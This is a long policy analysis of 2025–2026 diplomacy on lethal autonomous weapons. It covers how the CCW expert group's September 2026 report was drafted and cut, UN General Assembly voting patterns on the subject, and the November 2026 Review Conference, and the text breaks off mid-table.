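Poland and the three Baltic states have joined the American draft articles, and none of them is among the 44 names on the November 2025 paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland. Ukraine has endorsed neither document. The states nearest to Russia's war might be expected to oppose limits on autonomous weapons most strongly, because Ukraine needs drones that work despite Russian jamming and its neighbours are preparing for a similar war.

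That record is too thin to show a separate position shaped by the war. None of the five spoke on 7 or 8 September. Only the European Union spoke for Poland and the Baltic states, and it promised to build on the expert group's report. Australia, Canada and Japan also supported the American draft, so support for it does not depend on being near Russia.

Finland has a longer border with Russia than Poland or any of the Baltic states, and it left the mine treaty for the same reason they did. Yet it helped write the two-tier proposal of 2022 and signed the call to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The Finnish government evidently saw no conflict between needing landmines against Russia and accepting talks on limiting autonomous weapons.

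## What did states agree on in September 2026, and what was cut to get there?

On 4 September 2026 the expert group agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a set of rules and precautions for using them. Most of the rules restate existing law. Agreeing on the description was harder, because governments had argued for years over which weapons they were talking about. To reach consensus, the group cut several widely supported passages, most of them in the last two days.

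### From rolling text to report

The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote the first version in 2024 from governments' proposals and the group's earlier work. The campaign group Article 36 wrote in *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’* (2025) that states had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, but that an agreed set of rules could later become the basis for one.

Further versions followed in May and December 2025 and on 5 June 2026. On 7 July the Chair put the elements into a draft report, and on 3 September, with a day and a half of meetings left, he circulated a revised draft. The group was still working on it on the evening of Friday 4 September, so he stopped the clock, which is why the UN dates the agreement to 4 September and Human Rights Watch dates it to the early hours of the 5th. The Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states, the CCW's entire membership, had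 reached consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The table follows five subjects through the drafts. Its last column relies on how the Chair, delegates and campaigners described the adopted report.

| Subject | 18 December 2025 | June to 3 September 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | Weapons that "can" identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention | Adds an exclusion where people choose the specific target or group of targets | Weapons "capable of" these functions; exclusion kept |
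| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", with five measures | Measures kept, but no longer a restriction to military objects | Control and human judgement, with measures |
| Prohibitions | Weapons that cannot be used lawfully; uses with effects that cannot be anticipated and limited; making or acquiring unlawful weapons | Clause on making and acquiring cut on 3 September | Restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law; nothing on design or development |
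| Risk measures | Legal reviews, testing, training and bias | Adds predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | These four terms cut; use and effects must be understandable |
| Accountability | Human responsibility, training, investigation of incidents | Duties shortened on 3 September | Human responsibility and related measures kept |

### Paragraph 25: which weapons count

Paragraph 25 of the report gives the working description, or "characterization", of a lethal autonomous weapons system. The December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention.

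The Chair had removed "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). The word matters because a weapon has to perform every function on the list by itself to count as autonomous. If a soldier tells a drone what a tank looks like, someone could argue that the soldier did the identifying, so the drone is not autonomous. The December version addressed this argument by adding that a weapon still counts when an operator has set the parameters of its targets. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers doubted the addition was enough.

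By June the draft also excluded a weapon from the description if the people planning or carrying out the attack had themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. States spent much of 31 August arguing about this exclusion and two other points, according to the United Nations transcript.

One dispute was whether a weapon's purpose should matter. China wanted to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate worried about including equipment that lights up or marks targets but might kill someone in extreme circumstances. The Chair refused because armies often use weapons for something other than their original purpose. His example was the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved very effective against tanks. He added that intentions are not always clear. A design test would also have let manufacturers take a weapon out of the category by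 describing its purpose differently.

The other point was whether to add "with lethal force" to the opening sentence, which South Korea, the United States and Australia supported. Panama's delegate asked whether a weapon would still count if a civilian lost a limb but survived. The Chair answered that he needed the words to get consensus, and that another subparagraph already covered weapons used without loss of life. Switzerland suggested "with force" and Brazil "with physical force", and the United States was open to dropping "lethal". Some such phrase probably survived, since the Chair later explained how to read the words on "the manner of engagement".

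The exclusion raised the harder problem that a human decision gets out of date. Ireland argued that the longer a weapon operates, the less reliable an operator's original assessment of the target becomes. The Chair therefore proposed that people would have to determine the moment of engagement as well as the target. Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. Turkey objected that it would extend the text to loitering munitions and fire-and-forget weapons, because a person selects their target but the weapon determines when to strike. Singapore pointed out that nobody firing a torpedo at a moving ship knows exactly when it will hit.

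Turkey and Singapore were right about the wording, since a test that an ordinary torpedo fails is too broad, but they did not answer Ireland's concern. Britain suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack". Under either phrase, a commander would have had to consider delay without having to predict the second of impact.

### The Chair's reading, and an example

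On the final evening, before the adoption, the Chair put his interpretation of paragraph 25 on the record. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he told the formal session, according to the United Nations transcript. The paragraph's description does not depend on a weapon's purpose or main function. The group had considered proposals to make it do so but did not adopt them.

He also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category does not count as such a group, so a system that decides which objects within a category to identify, select and engage still falls within the description.

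Suppose an officer watches six armoured vehicles on a road through a reconnaissance drone. She launches six loitering munitions at them, and the software assigns a vehicle to each munition. The exclusion applies because she chose the group of targets herself. An hour later, she sends six more munitions to search a valley for anything that matches the profile of a tank. This time she has chosen only a category of target and the software finds the individual targets, so the exclusion does not apply and the munitions are covered.

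The Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, one of the Lieber Institute's examples, has a mode that resembles the valley case. The bomb learns the features of certain types of target before the strike and compares them with its camera images. People decide beforehand which types of object are lawful targets, and the weapon then identifies a particular object as a target.

The example of the armoured column also exposes a weakness in the Chair's reading. The officer used the same type of munition both times. If the description depends on capability, it covers the munition both times, because the munition could have searched for its own targets on the road too. If the exclusion depends on what the officer did, the same weapon can fall inside the category in one attack and outside it in the next. The Chair told delegates to read the subparagraph's sentences "together and consistently", but this does not settle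 which sentence takes priority.

Governments may well disagree about whether the munition is covered. The Pentagon's 2023 directive has a separate class of "semi-autonomous" weapons, intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected (Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). An American official could equate that class with the exclusion and treat the munition as not covered, while a treaty supporter could cite the Chair's statement on capability and treat it as covered.

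States also still disagree about missile defence. On 31 August Czechia did not want the description to automatically include defensive systems that respond to incoming threats under time pressure. The Chair's reading does not exempt such systems for being defensive, but paragraph 25 is also without prejudice to later understandings, so Czechia can ask for an exemption in the next round. Whether a weapon fits the description matters less than the long argument suggests, because humanitarian law covers it either way, as France reminded the group.

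### Control, judgement and the order of the words

The December draft called for context-appropriate human judgement and control and suggested five ways to ensure it. States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, so that users can anticipate and control the effects. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should disable itself. States should confine it to a defined area and to military objects.

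By July the restriction to military objects had been dropped. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for restoring it as a limit to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Other objects become lawful targets only temporarily. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but an autonomous weapon might strike it after it has resumed carrying civilians. The restriction would have kept autonomous weapons away from the targets whose status changes most easily. It would also have ruled out some lawful attacks, which may be why it was dropped.

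Varella (2026) reported in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* that many delegations in March had found the American alternative to the term "human control" too weak to protect civilians. The adopted text appears to have solved the problem with the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes the judgement but not necessarily the control. Turkey's delegate spoke of the report's references to "control and human judgment" on the last evening, and the Chair seems to have used the same phrase four days later, although the automatic transcript has "controlling human judgment". A government that dislikes "human control" can say that it never accepted the term, while Human Rights Watch can report that the text requires "human control and judgment".

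The drafters had similar trouble with how far a weapon may change its own mission. The December draft ruled out "significantly" modifying it without human intervention, and a later draft used "substantially". On 3 September the Chair switched to "material", which he considered less ambiguous, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of that day's meeting. All three words still require someone to judge how much change is allowed without human intervention.

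The December and June drafts also required "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Aurel Sari, the law professor who wrote the Lieber Institute's article, says this could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry out every part of it. He thinks only the first reading can be right. To verify a target, soldiers have to gather information, check that it is reliable, decide that this kind of object is a lawful target, and confirm that the particular object is of that kind. When a weapon finds its own targets, nobody can complete the last step before launch, because the weapon has not yet found a particular object. If only people could perform that step, every autonomous weapon would be illegal, which is not what the drafters intended.

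The ICRC answers that users must satisfy themselves, when they activate the weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful, and must limit the area, time and targets tightly enough to make that realistic. This may be possible in an empty stretch of sea. Even there, the weapon has to tell a warship from a tanker, so Sari seems right that the machine does part of the verifying. But his argument doesn't show that machines do it well enough, which depends on how predictable and reliable they are.

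### Predictability and reliability

The wording on predictability and reliability changed between drafts. In January 2026 some observers complained that the December version had dropped earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Acheson. By June that language had been restored, and the Chair's draft required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC and Human Rights Watch (2026) both considered this essential. Mexico welcomed the wording on 2 September, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026).

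The next day the Chair told the group that some delegations, which he did not name, objected because these were not agreed terms in humanitarian law and had no shared interpretation. He kept the terms and explained what they meant in this context, but the terms do not appear in the adopted report.

The objection is partly fair, because "explainable" has no settled legal meaning and a modern image-recognition system may be accurate even if no one can explain a particular decision. The objection to "reliable" seems weaker, since a soldier should be able to expect a reliable weapon. Varella reports that Pakistan had argued in March that states should ask whether a safeguard meets present-day challenges, not whether the word already appears in the law.

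The remaining text requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This is weaker than what was deleted, because an army can understand that a weapon mistakes one truck in five for a tank, and the weapon is still unreliable. Using such a weapon in a busy street would still be unlawful under the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but the deletion removed the standard by which governments could have compared weapons before using them.

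### What else went, and who wanted it gone

On 3 September, the Chair cut a paragraph on making and acquiring weapons. In the December draft, it said that states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The Chair explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He therefore removed the whole paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this, and Armenia regretted that the draft did not address transfers.

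Some supporters of new rules also criticized the clause. It let states keep a few of the forbidden weapons for training and developing countermeasures, an exception borrowed from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. In January, some observers had called this a loophole because humanitarian law already prohibits these weapons.

Human Rights Watch reports that other late changes removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations. The December version had covered ethics in half a sentence that asked states to ensure "due regard". Without the clauses on production and design, the text is mostly about how armed forces use these weapons. In 2018, China likewise wanted a ban to cover only use.

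Human Rights Watch also reports that the final text narrowed the applicable law from all international law to humanitarian law alone. The Chair's wording on 8 September was slightly different: control must ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations transcript. Governments that consider human rights law binding in wartime could read that phrase as including it. Neither version would cover police forces, which the ICRC fears may one day use autonomous weapons against people.

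Two other clauses are harder to trace. One, in the December draft, was a request that states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and attacks targets. On 2 September Mexico shared Belgium's concerns about the term "substantial" in the draft's provisions on legal reviews. Human Rights Watch does not list this clause among the deletions, but four days after the adoption France and the United States both said that work on the review of modified weapons was unfinished, so the group probably dropped the clause or left it too vague to settle the question.

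The other clause prohibited using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. The July draft still contained it, and the ICRC asked states to keep it. The ICRC later complained that the report lacked a ban on unpredictable weapons, but the clause may still have survived, because the ban the ICRC proposes goes further. Human Rights Watch found only restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. If the clause did survive in some form, it was no longer clear enough for either organisation to count it as a separate prohibition.

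Human Rights Watch blames the cuts on "certain states, including Russia and the United States", but does not say which state demanded which cut. The two governments' remarks on 3 September are consistent with this. South Korea, Canada and France could accept that day's draft as it stood, but Russia wanted "further fine-tuning", and the United States thought the main task left was to make sure the text stated legal principles accurately and did not present anything else as law. An objection to "predictable" and "traceable" would follow naturally from the American position, but the remarks do not prove that the United States made it. Austria later complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

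Treaty supporters had tried to prevent further cuts. On 3 September Switzerland called the draft the minimum basis for moving forward, Brazil called further dilution "untenable", and Belgium warned that the group could not weaken the text any further. The group then cut it again, and none of the three blocked the result. They may have judged that a weaker text was better than having none in November.

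### Accountability and legal reviews

States disagreed less about accountability. The December draft repeated that responsibility cannot pass to machines and asked for understandable controls, training and instructions. It also required states to suppress violations and to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents. On 3 September the Chair shortened the provisions on what a government would have to do after a suspected violation, to reflect states' differing obligations and to avoid "interfering in internal matters". The principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines survived because nobody disputed it.

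The provision on legal reviews may have become stronger in one respect. In December, reviews were on a list of things that states "should" do, and some observers complained that this turned an obligation into a recommendation. Turkey's delegate said that the relevant paragraph used "must" by the last evening, but he thought the word required little of Turkey.

### Turkey's statement

Shortly before the final break, Turkey said it was ready to join the consensus, subject to several conditions that its delegate asked the UN to record and publish. He called the elements "a solid basis for carrying this work forward". Turkey had prepared the statement to be read after the adoption.

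He said the elements did not prejudge the nature of any future instrument, create new legal obligations or change existing ones. The report's recommendations contained qualifiers to that effect, and Turkey would not have joined without them.

He then listed six paragraphs that used the word "must". In Turkey's view, the word reflects only obligations that a state already has. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains the duty to review new weapons, so it would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations. It accepted the six paragraphs as a "technical reference", without conceding that they reflected customary law, which would bind Turkey even without a treaty.

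He added that the references to control and human judgement set no new standard beyond humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. He called paragraph 25 purely descriptive, and said the clause on changes to a weapon's mission leaves room for autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits that a person has authorised beforehand.

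Turkey also repeated its long-standing position that the group's work should be neither a step towards nor the basis for a legally binding instrument. It said any document should remain a framework that records where states agree, and the CCW should continue to work by consensus. It also said nothing in the report should restrict legitimate research, development or industry, or oblige anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

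The Chair promised to put Turkey's statement on record and asked whether anyone else wanted to speak, but nobody did. Their silence doesn't mean other states agreed, since they still had a report to finish that night, and Turkey's interpretation doesn't bind them. But if a future negotiator argues that in 2026 all parties accepted a duty to review autonomous weapons, Turkey can point to the statement it made before the adoption.

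On some points, Turkey only spelled out what the text already allowed. Under its mandate, the group was not to prejudge the nature of an instrument, and a report by experts cannot create law. Few treaty supporters ask for a person to steer a weapon at every moment. But Turkey went further by treating the text as no basis for a treaty, which both the mandate and the report had left open.

### The same text as a first draft

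Austria drew the opposite conclusion on 8 September. Its delegate was disappointed by the report but said it was vital that the agreed elements now serve as the basis for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Human Rights Watch also criticised the cuts but still found the text sufficient for starting negotiations. Both see a limited text that every party has accepted as a useful starting point, because negotiators can add to it.

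The group's two recommendations were compatible with both views. It asked the Review Conference to endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and to decide by consensus how the group should continue its work.

Before the session, Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) suggested that opponents of a treaty might share supporters' interest in agreeing on the elements. Russia's conduct fits this. On 3 September its delegate said Russia had an interest in a successful result, but five days later he said he saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. An agreed report shows the CCW can produce results, which weakens the argument for moving the subject to New York, where Russia has no veto.

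### How much of the agreement is real?

Much of the report does not prevent any government from doing or arguing something it otherwise might. Governments gave up nothing by accepting that they must not attack civilians or use weapons that cannot comply with the law, because states had agreed on these rules long before 2024.

Paragraph 25 gives the parties their first common description of most of the weapons they are discussing. China did not get the design test it wanted, and a government will now find it harder to argue in Geneva that a weapon isn't autonomous because someone programmed its list of targets. Britain's old definition, which required a machine to understand "higher-level intent", would also be very difficult to defend against this text. The agreement is provisional, and it does not settle hard cases such as the officer's munitions.

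There is also some agreement on methods of control, since even Russia and the ICRC list many of the same ones. But the report does not settle how strict the limits on targets, time and area should be, so a commander could set a time limit of either ten minutes or ten days and still comply.

States agree least on what the firmest-sounding language means. Turkey reads "must" as a reminder of a state's existing duties, while a treaty supporter can read it as a draft of duties that all parties would share. States can also read "control and human judgment" in different ways. Negotiators who wanted to turn these words into a protocol would have to reopen the disagreements that the wording let the group avoid.

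## What do votes at the UN General Assembly add?

A General Assembly vote records each government's position, whereas the wording of the September report often hides who disagreed. The Assembly has considered autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly, or plenary, usually votes in December.

The table lists votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The percentage is the share of participating states that voted in favour, counting those that abstained as participants.

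| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | States voting no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (78/241) | 164–5–8 (92.7%) | 152–4–11 (91.0%) | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia (in committee) |
| 2024 (79/62) | 161–3–13 (91.0%) | 166–3–15 (90.2%) | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 (80/57) | 156–5–8 (92.3%) | 164–6–7 (92.7%) | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States; also Burundi in the plenary |
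| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – |

The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists the opponents in 2023, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives the 2026 total.

### What the resolutions asked for

The first resolution asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views, and it put autonomous weapons on the next year's agenda. It stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise but did not call for negotiations, as Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) acknowledged.

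The 2024 resolution arranged two days of informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member. The consultations had to support the expert group's work in Geneva "in full complementarity". Stop Killer Robots complained in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that a few highly militarised states had demanded changes that greatly narrowed the text. Human Rights Watch (2024) said the resolution created "a new forum", though the consultations lasted only two days and could not make decisions.

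In 2025 the Assembly arranged no further meetings. It encouraged states to hold "further exchanges" without saying where or how, and called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". That wording was closer to what treaty supporters wanted, but the Assembly did not settle the instrument's legal form and left the work in Geneva.

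The Assembly also softened its references to the Secretary-General's appeals. In 2024 it noted his "repeated calls" to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a binding instrument. The 2025 text, as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), noted his calls to "commence" them. The change partly reflected the fact that negotiations had not begun. In either year, a government could vote to note the appeal without agreeing with it.

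A yes vote in 2025 therefore shows support for completing the elements in the CCW and negotiating at some later date, but not whether a government wants a treaty or what it would want one to prohibit. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India all voted yes. Two months earlier, only 42 states had told the expert group they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted 76 such states, less than half the number that voted for the resolution.

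The sponsors might well have won a majority for a stronger resolution that opened treaty negotiations, since about 130 states support a binding instrument by the campaign's count. But a near-unanimous vote for a weak text also has some value, because it makes opponents look isolated and gives undecided governments little reason to join them.

Sponsorship is a stricter test than voting, since a government has to put its name to the text. The campaign's lists show 43 sponsors in 2023 and 27 in 2024. United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), the committee's own record, names 31 for 2025. (The UN library's United Nations catalogue entry includes Russia and China among the sponsors, although Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained.)

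NATO members almost disappeared from the lists of sponsors. Fifteen sponsored the 2023 resolution, three sponsored the next one, and only Belgium sponsored the one after that. Germany and Italy stopped sponsoring, but both voted yes in 2025 and had backed Brazil's call for negotiations in Geneva that September. Their enthusiasm for dealing with the subject in New York had probably faded more than their enthusiasm for new rules.

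### Why the totals mislead

Human Rights Watch called the 166 votes in favour in December 2024 a record and took them as evidence that negotiations were urgent. That was 14 more than in the 2023 plenary, but 17 more states took part, and the share in favour fell slightly. A year later, the number in favour fell by two, but the share rose from 90.2% to 92.7%.

Comparing the committee and plenary votes helps separate changes of position from absences. In 2023 the plenary voted three days before Christmas, and ten fewer states took part than in committee. Yes votes fell by 12, while votes against and abstentions together rose by two. Most of the fall in yes votes therefore came from delegations that did not take part.

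In 2024 the yes total rose by five between the two votes. A forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, attributes the rise to Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. Abstentions also rose, by two, so the extra yes votes probably came from states that had missed the first vote.

The figures are clearest for 2025, when eight more states took part in the plenary than in the committee and the yes total rose by eight. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names every state that voted no or abstained. Compared with the committee's list, it shows only one recorded change of position, by Burundi, which abstained in the committee and voted no in the plenary.

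A state's absence from a vote is not reliable evidence that it doubts the resolution. Cabo Verde, Tonga and Venezuela sponsored the 2025 resolution but do not appear among the states that voted on it in committee.

In 2026, 163 states voted in favour, seven more than in the previous year's committee vote. The increase may again reflect higher attendance. If 177 states took part, 92% voted in favour, much as before, but if 185 did, the share fell to 88%.

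### Which states changed their votes

The committee votes of 2023 and 2025 each had five votes against and eight abstentions, but many of the states that voted against or abstained were different in 2025.

| Change in committee, 2023 to 2025 | States |
|---|---|
| No to yes | India, Mali, Niger |
| Abstained to yes | United Arab Emirates |
| Yes to no | United States |
| Abstained to no | Israel, North Korea |
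| Abstained to not voting | Syria |
| Yes or not voting, to abstained | Argentina, Burundi, Nicaragua, Poland |

North Korea had already switched to voting no by 2024. Belarus and Russia voted no in both 2023 and 2025, while China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey abstained both times.

These changes explain little of the fall in yes votes from 164 to 156. Four states moved to yes, the United States moved from yes to no, and up to four other states may have moved from yes to abstaining. On their own, these changes would have left the total between one vote lower and three votes higher. States that did not vote in 2025 account for a net loss of 7 to 11 yes votes.

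Poland was the only EU member that did not vote for the resolution as a whole. Latvia, Lithuania and Romania voted for it but abstained on several of its paragraphs. Ukraine took part in none of the committee's twelve votes on the text, probably deliberately, since it voted on a resolution about military AI the same day. These votes are better evidence of reluctance among states near Russia than anything those states said in Geneva in September 2026. But Finland and Estonia, which also border Russia, supported the resolution and every paragraph put to a separate vote.

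### Why the United States voted no

The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and against the 2025 one. This change matters more than any other in the record because it put the leading supporter of a non-binding instrument on the same side as Russia. The percentages don't show this because they give the United States and Burundi equal weight.

The 2025 resolution called for less activity in New York than the one the United States had supported a year earlier, so an objection to talks outside the CCW cannot fully explain the change in the US position. The phrase "with a view to future negotiations" is a more likely cause, because governments could later cite it as a commitment to negotiate a treaty.

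When the committee voted separately on eleven paragraphs of the resolution, the United States supported seven and opposed four. It alone opposed the twelfth paragraph of the preamble, and Russia and Israel joined it in opposing the tenth. The other two were operative paragraphs, which contain the Assembly's decisions and requests. Russia and Israel also opposed the third operative paragraph, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia also opposed the fourth. The UN record identifies paragraphs only by number, however, so these votes can't be matched reliably to particular phrases.

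Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) also lists the United States among the ten delegations that explained their votes, but the list does not give their arguments. It records that the United States, Iran and Russia requested the separate votes on paragraphs. The choice of paragraphs shows that the American objection was selective, but does not explain the objection.

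After the American government changed in January 2025, the United States took a harder line in votes on other subjects too. In 2024 it abstained on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, but in 2025 it voted no. It cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the nuclear test ban treaty, which it signed in 1996, and also opposed two resolutions on other military uses of AI.

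A broader turn against UN arms control therefore probably explains much of the change. But the new administration would have had little reason to support seven paragraphs if it had objected only to the UN. It seems to have been less willing to overlook wording it disliked in order to vote with the majority. In September 2026 it still joined the consensus in Geneva, where it could get the wording changed before agreeing.

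### Six other states, and their votes on paragraphs

The next table shows how Russia, India, China, Israel, Iran and Turkey voted. Its last column counts their votes in favour, against and abstaining on the eleven paragraphs put to separate votes in 2025. The UN's summary for 2024 lists the three states that voted against but not the 15 that abstained, so five entries for that year are marked only "not against".

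| State | 2023 committee | 2024 plenary | 2025 committee | Paragraphs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | No | No | No | 0–5–6 |
| India | No | Not against | Yes | 8–0–3 |
| China | Abstained | Not against | Abstained | 0–0–11 |
| Israel | Abstained | Not against | No | 1–2–8 |
| Iran | Abstained | Not against | Abstained | 0–0–11 |
| Turkey | Abstained | Not against | Abstained | 0–0–11 |

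Russia is the only one of the six that has opposed every resolution, but it objects to some parts of the text much more strongly than to others. In 2025 it abstained on six of the eleven paragraphs, and no state voted against five of those six.

India appears to have moved furthest, from opposition to support, but the resolution had also come closer to India's position. The 2025 text called on the CCW to finish its work, which India favours, and arranged no new talks in New York. India abstained on three paragraphs, including the third operative one, and ten months later it asked the Review Conference only for continued deliberations. Its yes vote therefore does not show that it supports a treaty.

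China abstained on every paragraph and on the resolution as a whole. A government that wanted a strong ban might have supported this mild resolution as a first step, or abstained because it was too weak. China's abstention on the whole text could mean that it found the text too weak or that it wanted to avoid committing itself. Its abstentions on paragraphs that nobody opposed suggest that it mainly wanted to avoid commitment, which is consistent with its silence in Geneva about a ban.

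Turkey's eleven abstentions fit the reservations it recorded before joining the consensus in September 2026. Iran has no vote in the CCW but has one in the Assembly, where it abstained on every paragraph.

Israel supported one paragraph, opposed two and abstained on eight, and we learn more from these votes than from its short speeches in Geneva. The two it opposed, the tenth paragraph of the preamble and the third operative paragraph, each received 135 votes in favour, and no other paragraph received fewer. Japan and South Korea abstained on both, then voted for the resolution as a whole. Britain supported all eleven paragraphs, but it also delivered an explanation of vote on behalf of a group of states.

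### The Secretary-General's report and the New York consultations

The 2023 resolution was mildly worded, but it helped the debate because governments could make any argument in their submissions without other states' consent. Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* found that many governments and campaigners used their submissions to express frustration that the expert group had made no notable progress after years of deliberation.

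Governments discussed the report in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, at consultations held under the second resolution. According to Stop Killer Robots, 96 states attended, about half of the UN's membership. They could raise matters that get less attention in Geneva, where the expert group concentrates on the law of war. The programme published by Reaching Critical Will listed separate sessions on law, humanitarian effects, security, technology and ethics, with briefings from the UN human rights office and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime.

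On most of these subjects, far fewer governments spoke than attended. Twenty-one spoke individually after the briefing by the chair of the Geneva group, but only eight did in the session on technology and ten in the one on ethics. Austria, Ireland and El Salvador spoke in all five thematic sessions. Of the major powers that resist a treaty, only Russia spoke in any of the five, and only in the session on law.

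States outside the CCW used the opportunity. Nigeria spoke on security and technology, Egypt on security, and Kiribati on humanitarian effects and security. That October, Malaysia told the First Committee that it welcomed the consultations and was following the Geneva talks even though it had not joined the convention, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 15th plenary meeting* (2025).

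Stop Killer Robots urged states to meet again in New York and to prepare a more ambitious resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026. The Assembly did neither. Its 2025 resolution encouraged more exchanges but left governments to organise them, and relied on the Geneva talks to produce a result.

### Why some governments prefer Geneva

Russia told the First Committee in October 2025 that the expert group was the "optimal platform" for discussing autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so it cannot outvote Russia as the Assembly can. Human Rights Watch (2024) accused a handful of major military powers of exploiting the consensus rule to stop treaty negotiations.

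Some states that want a treaty also prefer Geneva. Algeria told the same October meeting that a binding instrument could not wait any longer, and that the expert group was essential to negotiating it. El Salvador, which also wants a binding instrument, pointed to its joint proposal with other countries for a sixth CCW protocol. Singapore, which joined the convention only in 2024, called the group the appropriate forum for "practical, multidisciplinary discussions".

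The 2025 vote illustrates Singapore's worry about a treaty that the most capable states don't join. The resolution won 164 votes, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it and China abstained. If the subject moved to the Assembly, these states could no longer block a text, but they would have no new reason to follow it. Running talks in both places would also stretch small delegations and let governments use each set of talks as a reason to delay the other.

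Stop Killer Robots would still prefer a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The Assembly meets that description, but states without a veto can weaken a text there if its sponsors want their votes. Militarised states narrowed the 2024 resolution even though they could not have blocked it. The sponsors accepted the weaker text, but Russia still voted against it.

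## Why did the November 2026 Review Conference not open treaty negotiations?

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what should follow the expert group's September report. Most parties wanted to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia could not stop the General Assembly's resolutions, but it had a veto at the conference and would not accept the word "negotiate". So early on Saturday 21 November, the conference told the group to "elaborate" an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

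### The dispute over observers

The dispute began a week earlier, at two annual CCW meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war. Both ended without an agenda because Russia wanted new limits on when observers could speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Under Russia's proposal, observers would get a single slot at the end of the day and have to speak "in a non-politicised manner". If any party complained of a breach, the whole slot would end.

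Russia aimed the conditions at the European Union, an observer since 1995 that had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, said the conditions amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers say. The United States also objected to the conditions, so it and Russia, the two leading opponents of a treaty, did not act together on procedure.

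Russia then blocked the Review Conference's agenda on its first day, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that delegates got around this by negotiating informally, without the EU or the other observers. They never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which gives a full account of the final document.

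The procedural fight took time, but it probably didn't decide the result. States agreed on a mandate even without an agenda, and on the last night Russia objected to the wording of the stronger drafts. Closed meetings made the talks harder to reconstruct. Much of what outsiders know about the drafts comes from Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. His account of Russia's motives is hearsay, but the last wording he reports matches the adopted text.

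### The competing mandates

States came to the conference with different plans for what kind of text to produce and how long to take. Seven repeated their October proposal for a protocol within a year, Peru proposed two years for a protocol, and the United States wanted five years for a non-binding text.

| Mandate | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
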